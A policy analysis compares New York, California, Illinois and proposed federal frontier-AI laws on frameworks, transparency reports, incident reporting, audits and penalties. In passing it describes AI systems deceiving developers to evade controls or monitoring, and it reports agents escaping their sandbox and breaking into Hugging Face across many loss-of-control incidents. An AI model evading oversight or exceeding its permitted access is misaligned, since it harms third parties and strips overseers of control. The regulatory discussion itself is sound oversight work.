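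The Act exempts these summaries from public-records requests, but the exemption mistakenly cites section 1421 instead of section 1422, which contains the duty to send them. A court would probably overlook the error, since the Act also requires DIGIT to provide a confidential way to submit the summaries. DIGIT may still pass summaries and incident reports to other agencies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

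**Incident reports.** All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so it can't wait to finish its investigation. It may amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the 24-hour notice does not replace the report to DIGIT.

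The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

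The first three require harm. A developer would not have to report the theft of its most capable model under this Act unless someone was hurt, even if the thieves succeeded because staff had ignored the security measures in the framework. A break-in to another company's website by an AI agent would not qualify on its own either. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says a few states have filed or are considering actions over such intrusions, and that states have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws in cases of alleged harm from AI.

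DIGIT may let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead, if it finds the rule equivalent or stricter. A developer that wants this option must declare its intention to DIGIT and send it copies of the federal reports. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the New York Act. The declaration concerns future reporting, and the developer does not have to state whether it has complied so far.

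### What a developer can leave unsaid

If the Act is in force when the invented developer skips the power-grid evaluation of its third model, it violates the Act by breaching its own framework. The table shows what the developer would have to disclose in each document.

| Document | Required content | Must it reveal the skipped evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | No |
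| Transparency report on the third model | Summaries of the assessments the developer conducted, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Not expressly, but it must not mislead readers about the evaluation |
| Quarterly summary | Any assessment of risk from internal use | No, because the evaluation concerned the model's release to customers |
| Incident report | Critical safety incidents | No, unless one of the four events occurred |
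| Registration statement | Identity, addresses, ownership and contacts | No |

The transparency report comes closest. It must summarise the assessments that the developer conducted under its framework, and the developer did not conduct this one. A report that described only the other evaluations might be lawful, and a careful reader could notice the omission by comparing the report with the framework. A statement that the developer had completed every evaluation its framework required would be false. Vaguer claims are harder to judge, but saying that the developer assessed the model "in accordance with" its framework would probably mislead most readers, even if every evaluation described in the report was real.

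If the report did claim that the evaluation took place, the employee's discovery of the gap in November raises the question of whether the developer must correct it. The person who wrote the claim may have had good reason to believe it, in which case the good-faith exception would probably cover the original statement. The Act contains no express duty to correct a transparency report, although it penalises a developer for failing to correct false information in its registration statement. Leaving the report online would still be risky, because the Attorney General could argue that the developer was repeating a claim it now knew to be false. Correcting the report is the safe course, but it would tell the public about the lapse. A developer that had never mentioned the evaluation would have nothing to correct. The Act therefore puts more pressure on developers that publish detailed accounts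 of their testing, which unfortunately discourages them from publishing that detail.

The state can also question developers, because one of the registration contacts has to receive inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. If DIGIT wrote to ask whether a developer had followed its framework that year, the ban on false statements would apply to the reply, so DIGIT would get something close to a compliance statement without a new rule. However, the Act does not expressly require a developer to answer, and it gives DIGIT no express power to inspect records. The Attorney General, by contrast, can subpoena documents under a separate New York law on repeated fraud or illegality.

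She may also hear from employees. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes. The employee who found the missing result could use the portal, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so that employee would have to rely on other laws if the developer retaliated. Members of the public can report suspected critical safety incidents to DIGIT, but the Act provides no similar channel for reporting a broken commitment that caused no incident.

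### Two sets of penalties

The Attorney General and DIGIT enforce different parts of the Act by different procedures.

| | Attorney General | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A large frontier developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework | A developer operates without a current registration statement, puts false information in it or fails to pay its share of costs on time |
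| Amount | Up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity | $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of costs |
| Procedure | A civil lawsuit | Notice and a hearing before DIGIT imposes the penalty |

The Attorney General does not have to hold an administrative hearing first, but she has to prove her case in court. For DIGIT's penalties, the Act does not specify how much notice a developer should get or who conducts the hearing, but New York's general law on administrative procedure requires reasonable notice and a chance to present evidence.

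At $1,000 a day, a full year without registering would cost $365,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. But because the registration statement is a document the Act requires developers to send, the Attorney General could also sue over the same failure and seek up to $1 million. Under the Act, DIGIT's penalty is added to any others. When the portal opened, a state spokesperson gave no details of how New York would act against companies that did not register, according to Infobae.

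The Act has a larger gap for smaller frontier developers. They must publish basic transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on the Attorney General's penalties refers only to large frontier developers. The state would have to rely on other laws to penalise a smaller developer that hid an incident. The Act also gives private parties no right to sue under it.

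### The portal and the people enforcing the Act

New York opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, and the Department has told large frontier developers to register by 1 January. No developer's registration appears to have been public by late November, but this is weak evidence that developers are reluctant to register, because the deadline had not passed and the requirement to publish a list of filers had not taken effect.

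DIGIT is still small. In September, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as Deputy Director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that more full-time staff were due in the following weeks and months, and that Department employees with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. The state's new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. These reviews could reveal weaknesses in a framework, but the reviewers would need a developer's internal records to check whether the developer had followed it.

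On 17 November, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act from within the Economic Justice Division and work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also propose policy and give technical help to other investigations. Legal 500 reported in late November that the office was still hiring attorneys for the unit, whose remit also includes companion chatbots, data security and intimate images shared without consent.

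From 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed and any changes to the Act it recommends. It could use that report to ask the legislature to require developers to file an annual compliance statement, which would avoid litigation over DIGIT's rulemaking power.

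## California's SB 53: published frameworks and a ban on false statements

New York took much of its amended Act from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California law's main compliance provisions are in one section, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces in full. That section does not require an annual statement about compliance.

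SB 53 omits two requirements that were in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, who would have had to describe how he or she had checked. It would also have required annual outside audits, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

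### How the law works without a certificate

As in New York, a large frontier developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and the "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework for that model. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

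Together these duties achieve some of what a certificate would, because each report contains several claims about compliance and the developer is liable if they are false. But no officer has to sign the report or state that the developer did everything it promised.

The timing of the transparency report also leaves gaps. A developer publishes the report on or before the day it deploys the model, but its framework may include promises about later actions, such as repeating a test every six months. The developer never has to report on those promises unless it deploys another version. It also doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company.

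Checking a report is also laborious, because a developer may put the required information in a longer document, such as a system card (a technical account of a model and its tests). An outsider checking whether the developer kept its commitments has to search the system card for each commitment in the framework.

### The good-faith exception, word by word

The ban exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". No court appears to have interpreted these words in SB 53, so this reading is based on the text and on how courts treat similar language.

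The exception applies only to the ban on false statements and does not excuse a breach of the framework. Suppose the invented developer from the earlier sections announces, honestly and reasonably but wrongly, that it ran its power-grid evaluation on all four models. It would not be liable for the announcement, but it could still owe up to $1 million for the skipped evaluation.

A court would judge a statement by what the developer knew when the statement was "made," so a later discovery does not make a reasonable statement unreasonable. If the developer repeats the claim in its next report, that is a new statement and needs its own justification.

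**"In good faith"** ordinarily means honestly and without intent to deceive. This is harder to apply to a company than to a person, because an employee in communications might sincerely write that an evaluation took place while the testing team knows it did not. The section does not specify whose honesty counts. A court could attribute the team's knowledge to the company and refuse the exception, or it could consider only what the writer believed.

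The words "and was reasonable" add a second condition, so honesty alone is not enough. This condition would probably decide the case of the communications employee, since it is hard to see how a company acts reasonably if it publishes a claim about a test without asking the people who run it.

How much checking is reasonable "under the circumstances" depends on the occasion. A chief executive who answers an unexpected question in an interview can't consult the release records first, but the people who write a transparency report can. An employee's warning would also raise the standard, as would a claim specific enough to confirm with one look at the records.

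A developer that never investigated could satisfy the first condition, because it could honestly believe its statement, but it would usually fail the second. Its best argument is that the section requires the *statement* to be reasonable and does not mention inquiry, whereas the federal deposit insurance rule expressly requires a bank's officer to certify "after due inquiry". The developer might add that its release software blocks any model without a full set of test results, and that nobody had ever reported a fault. That seems a fair defence if someone had checked that the software worked, but otherwise the developer was only assuming that it complied.

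Stating compliance as a belief would not help a developer much. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a company may mislead investors by saying it believes its conduct is lawful if it never consulted a lawyer. By analogy, "we believe we followed our framework" implies that the developer checked whether it had.

The section does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. California courts usually place that burden on the party that relies on an exception, so a developer would probably have to show what it checked, which gives it a reason to keep records. But a developer that makes no claim about compliance does not need the exception.

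### What the law does about silence

A developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53, but nothing in section 22757.12 requires it to disclose the breach. Its silence is a violation only if it makes something else the developer said misleading. A few other duties could still reveal the breach.

As in New York, a developer must publicly justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Suppose the invented developer finds the missing result in November and drops the power-grid evaluation from its framework in December. It may explain that a newer test works better, if that is true. But if the real reason is that its staff keep running out of time, mentioning only the newer test would be misleading. If the developer instead keeps the commitment and quietly resolves to do better, it has no change to justify. The annual review does not require it to disclose the missing result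 either, because the developer has to review its framework and not its own conduct.

SB 53 allows redactions on the same grounds as New York's law. Avoiding embarrassment is not one of them, so a developer could not redact an admission merely because it revealed a lapse. But a developer could lawfully redact a commitment and then break it, and no outsider would be able to tell.

Developers send their quarterly summaries of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' general counsel. As in New York, a developer that skipped an assessment has nothing to summarise. But the ban on false statements also covers statements that aren't public, so a developer may not mislead the Office in these summaries.

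The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as New York, under which a break-in alone does not count.

The 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, but Mondaq's guide warns that the law does not define "discover". A developer with weak monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so report fewer. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed over the attack.

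### Employees who report a lapse

SB 53 protects whistleblowers more than New York's Act does. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a danger or a violation of the law, which includes breaking the developer's own framework. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Davis Polk, the developer must also remind employees of these rights every year. Employees can sue, but only for a court order and legal fees. Mondaq's guide says that once an employee proves a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

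SB 53 protects the employee who found the missing power-grid result if testing is part of her job. If she only files records, she may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report violations of any statute.

A large frontier developer must also have an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Under the part of SB 53 in the state's Labor Code, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Once an employee has reported the skipped evaluation, the company's leaders will soon know about it, and the company will struggle to use the good-faith exception to defend a later claim that it ran every test. The channel therefore serves part of the purpose of a reasonable-inquiry rule, but only if an employee reports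 the problem.

### The incentive to write vague commitments

A developer must follow its own document, so the state could penalise it for breaking any precise promise it makes there. The table shows three ways the invented developer could have worded its commitment on power grids, and what each wording would mean for the release without a test.

| Wording of the commitment | Did the release break it? | What the state would have to prove |
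|---|---|---|
| "We run the power-grid evaluation before every release" | Yes | That one release has no result |
| "We run evaluations appropriate to each model's risks" | Perhaps | That this model needed the evaluation |
| "Our safety team considers whether further testing is needed" | Not if the team considered it | That nobody considered it |

A developer that used the third wording could skip the evaluation four times and truthfully claim full compliance.

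SB 53 limits the problem of vague frameworks in three ways. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and a developer that left one out would be in breach. It must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer that commits to a named standard can't reinterpret it as easily as its own wording, because other people wrote the detail. Finally, the transparency reports must summarise real assessments, so even a developer with a vague framework has to show the public roughly what it tested, and readers can compare that with its competitors' tests.

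These requirements set no minimum level of detail. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and the section does not require any state body to approve it. The duty to justify changes may even encourage developers to start with vague promises, since they would have to publicly defend any retreat from precise ones.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose their own tests, because if the legislature had named particular tests in 2025, some would probably be obsolete by now. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a lighter approach than SB 1047, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. But the legislature could have left the choice to developers and still required them to name the tests they chose.

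### The Carnegie study and the means of verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the developers claim. The study concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also argues that SB 53 should not be the final step in governing advanced AI.

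The study's writers know the subject firsthand. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports, and another works at Anthropic. A member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Section 22757.12 does not empower any agency to inspect a developer's records or require one to compare the developer's conduct with its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law had "no systematic way to verify compliance" and would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Brookings is more favourable, and describes the framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. That fairly describes what the state learns about risk. On compliance, the advocacy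 group has the better argument, because developers write all of those documents themselves and do not have to mention broken commitments in any of them.

California has begun to add independent verification. In September 2026, Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should have to work inside the leading developers, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out as a weakness of this plan that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

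### Enforcement by the Attorney General

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties against a developer for making a false statement or failing to follow its framework, and he does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026).

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53, but some of the allegations resemble SB 53 violations. The state claims that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

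OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 may have allowed OpenAI to leave the rest undisclosed, since it requires reports only of critical safety incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

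The older law has some advantages for the state. A business practice can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company meant no harm, so OpenAI could not defend itself merely by showing good faith. OpenAI might argue that SB 53's exception also protects it under the older law, but that would probably fail because the California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a practice is not lawful merely because one statute does not forbid it. The state can also ask a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models.

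The penalties are harder to compare because the total depends on how a court counts violations. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But the total can be much larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million under this law and a related one on false advertising, counting misleading marketing materials individually.

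The dispute also shows how hard it is to verify a developer's account after the fact. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened, though she cautions that this depends on the parties not settling first.

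## Illinois and the proposed FRONTIER Act: an outside auditor reports deviations

California and New York prohibit a developer from lying about whether it followed its framework, but neither state requires an outsider to check. Illinois's new law, SB 315, will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, including any material deviations. Much of the rest of the law follows California's and New York's. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a very similar audit and add a second, more demanding review for the biggest developers.

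### When the Illinois audits start

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July, but the Daily Herald reported that he signed it on a Monday, which was the 6th. None of the law's deadlines depends on the signing date.

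Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* could also mislead a company about when it must start hiring an auditor. It gives the date as 1 January 2028 or "within 90 days after becoming a large frontier developer". The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, says the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, "whichever is later", so the 90 days are a grace period. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, and its duty to hire an auditor would begin around 1 April.

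The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audit requirement. Registration, incident reports and transparency reports start then, but the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028. An auditor hired on the first day of 2028 would therefore have almost no conduct to examine under the Illinois framework duty. The statute sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and a developer could argue that hiring an auditor in December 2028 satisfies the duty for that year. The first published reports might not appear until 2029.

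### Who may be the auditor

Illinois does not license auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's results. But the developer chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor may also sell the developer other services, such as testing its models. The law also doesn't limit how many years in a row a firm may audit the same developer.

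The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards on matters like how many records to sample, but AI safety auditing has no equally settled standards. Competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether to look at every release or only a sample. If the auditor looked at only two of the invented developer's four releases, the auditor could easily miss the skipped power-grid evaluation.

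The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The auditor will therefore see redacted commitments, which outsiders can't check in California or New York. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking. Those rules are understandable when the documents describe how to steal a model, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding.

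### What the auditor has to report

The audit covers the law's whole section on frameworks. The auditor checks whether the framework covers the required topics and whether the developer followed it. The auditor also checks whether the developer published transparency reports, sent the state quarterly risk summaries and avoided false statements. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

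The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe and explain them, including the developer's rationale, and give any recommendations for improving how the developer ensures compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff real responsibility for them. The report must also include the audit's methods, the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

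"Substantially complied" and "material deviations" are separate findings, so a report could contain both. An auditor might conclude that the invented developer substantially complied because it kept dozens of commitments, and still describe the skipped evaluation as a material deviation. Under New York's cybersecurity rule, by contrast, a single material failure prevents a company from certifying compliance for the year. The Illinois report can be more informative because it doesn't reduce a year's conduct to one of two categories, but a developer can also quote only the favourable finding in a press release.

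The requirement to explain the rationale goes further than New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance, which covers the nature and extent of a failure but not the reason for it. If the team skipped the evaluation because it ran short of time, the auditor should say so. Readers could then judge whether the team is likely to skip it again.

### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency). It keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

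The law gives the state no express right to the unredacted report. The Agency and the Attorney General may ask for access, but the statute grants them the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports in their possession from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to obtain some. The Attorney General could probably get one in a lawsuit.

The developer might seek to redact the finding about the skipped evaluation on public-safety grounds, arguing that publishing it would tell attackers which of its models nobody had tested for helping to attack a power grid. That argument is at least plausible, especially before the developer runs the missing test. The public version might then say only that the developer missed one testing commitment, and the officials who decide whether to sue would start with the same version. It would have been better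 to give those officials the full report and keep it confidential.

### Penalties in Illinois

A large frontier developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The same limits apply to failing to follow the framework, making a prohibited false statement, and failing to publish a required document. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

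A developer that hires an honest auditor may therefore give the Attorney General evidence for a case against it. The law does not reduce the penalty when an audit reveals the violation, although the amount depends on the violation's severity. Most developers should still prefer the audit, because refusing it would be an obvious violation, while a deviation found by an auditor might not lead to a lawsuit. They are more likely to be tempted to look for a lenient auditor than to refuse an audit.

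The law sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. A client or investor who relied on the report might sue, and the auditor's reputation would suffer if anyone found out.

Illinois also requires a registration statement like New York's, with the same daily penalty of $1,000, but developers must renew it every year.

### The federal version of the audit

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act copies much of the Illinois audit, including the findings on substantial compliance and material deviations, the rationale, the recommendations and the lead auditor's signature. The table lists the main differences.

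| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which includes following the framework | Compliance with the framework |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Timely access to materials, records, staff and systems |
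| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
| Maximum penalty for having no audit | $1 million, then $3 million for a later violation | $1 million for each day |

The federal auditor would examine a narrower question but have better means of answering it. Access to staff matters in a case like the skipped evaluation, where the records might show only that a result is missing and the auditor would have to ask someone why. The spending test would also cover some well-funded developers whose revenue is too low for the Illinois law to apply.

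The bill goes further than Illinois in addressing weak frameworks. The Commerce Department would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These could force developers to replace vague promises with commitments that an auditor can check, although the bill lets the Department decide how detailed the requirements are.

The bill seems inconsistent about what the government receives. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (a post the bill would create) access only to a redacted version of the audit report. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions under the same section. The second clause appears to cover audit reports, since developers must publish them, but Congress should make this clear.

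### What the auditor decides, and what remains with the developer

Under a rule like New York's, the hypothetical developer's officers would decide whether the skipped evaluation was material, but in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor decides. The officers can argue that it wasn't material, but they can't settle the question by signing a certificate. They also can't avoid the auditor's judgment by filing nothing, because having no audit is itself a violation.

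The developer still writes the framework, picks the auditor and decides what to redact. It also supplies most of the explanation for any deviation, and an auditor may have trouble telling whether a mistake was honest. Neither audit clause requires the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or set a date for fixing deviations. The public might not learn whether the developer ran the missing test until the next year's report.

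The developer also doesn't have to tell anyone when its employee finds the gap in November. If the next audit is months away, the developer can wait and hope the auditor misses the gap. An annual disclosure would also come late, but the officers would have to disclose a material failure they knew about even if no outsider had noticed it.

No company officer signs the audit report, whereas US securities law requires both officers' certificates and, for larger companies, an auditor's opinion on financial controls. A chief executive who never asked about the framework all year would face no personal consequence under these audit clauses, because she would not have signed a false statement. The auditor might criticise the company's controls, which could embarrass her.

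### The ban on knowing falsehoods

The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements is much narrower than the state bans. It applies only to transparency reports, and only if the developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression about a required subject. The state laws cover false statements about compliance with the framework wherever a large developer makes them, including in a letter to an auditor.

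If a communications employee wrote in a transparency report that every evaluation took place, without asking the testing team, and some had not, the developer would probably violate SB 315, just as it would California's law. Under the federal bill, the government would have to show that the developer knew the claim was false, perhaps by attributing the testing team's knowledge to the company. If no one had yet noticed the missed evaluations, the developer would probably not be liable under that bill.

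The bill adds the same good-faith exception as California's law, which seems redundant because a developer can hardly tell a deliberate lie in good faith. The ban on conveying a false impression is more useful. A report might violate it without containing a false sentence if it described three evaluations in detail and left readers thinking these were all the framework required.

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to file a registration statement containing the same kind of information as New York's. A developer that operated without a current statement, put false information in it or paid its fee late would owe $10,000 a day, ten times the daily penalty in New York and Illinois. A year of penalties would total $3.65 million, which is small for a developer that spends billions on training. The general penalty of up to $1 million a day, which is in the same section of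 the bill, might also apply. The bill doesn't say whether both do, so a court might hold that the specific penalty replaces the general one.

The bill would also make developers report loss of control of a model or theft of its weights even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws don't require.

### The nearest thing to a disclosure with a remediation plan

A licensed outsider, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), would separately assess very large frontier developers. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

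The assessment leads to an exchange with short deadlines:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It lists any failures and the corrective actions it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
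4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a "post-assessment report". This includes the IVO's finding on whether the developer conformed to its framework, any significant concerns and the opinion on the repairs.

The IVO must tell the Under Secretary within seven days if it later determines that a statement in the developer's post-assessment report is no longer accurate. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The clause does not include the word "knowingly", which makes it stricter than the bill's standard for transparency reports.

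In some ways this is stronger than New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance. DFS doesn't have to approve a bank's remediation plan, but here an expert must say whether the plan is good enough. The regulator also receives the findings directly, before the developer can soften them. However, the bill doesn't list the developer's own description of its plan among the contents of the post-assessment report. The Under Secretary would see an opinion about the plan but might need a further regulation to see the plan itself.

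The process also depends on an outsider finding the problem. A developer would not have to start it by admitting a failure, and no officer would have to certify that there were none. The proposal therefore does not offer a choice between certification and disclosure, although it comes closer than any other federal proposal.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

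Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is therefore too early to say whether the rewrite contains a certification duty.

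Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House, and Frank Pallone is likely to chair the committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). These changes probably favour Trahan's version.

The rewrite could preserve the Illinois audit. The July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Rep. Trahan's office named SB 315 as one of the laws this clause targeted. The federal law could have displaced the Illinois audit before anyone performed one. Under the November summary, state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. Illinois could argue that its audit qualifies because it covers more duties, but a developer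 could respond that the federal law gives its auditor better access and sets much higher penalties.

SB 315 already has its own way to avoid two audits. A developer may follow a federal law instead of SB 315 only if the Agency has designated that law as equivalent and it requires comparable outside audits.

### Other bills and the White House Accord

No other federal or state bill for frontier developers appears to require a company to either certify compliance after reasonable inquiry or disclose noncompliance. Most rely on published plans, incident reports and outside reviewers.

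The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have required licensed IVOs to conduct twice-yearly audits of developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It was later divided into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act kept the six-month interval, but only for very large developers.

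Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models. The evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The law firm mentions no certificate by company officers, but its summary is short and may have left one out, and the draft is not public.

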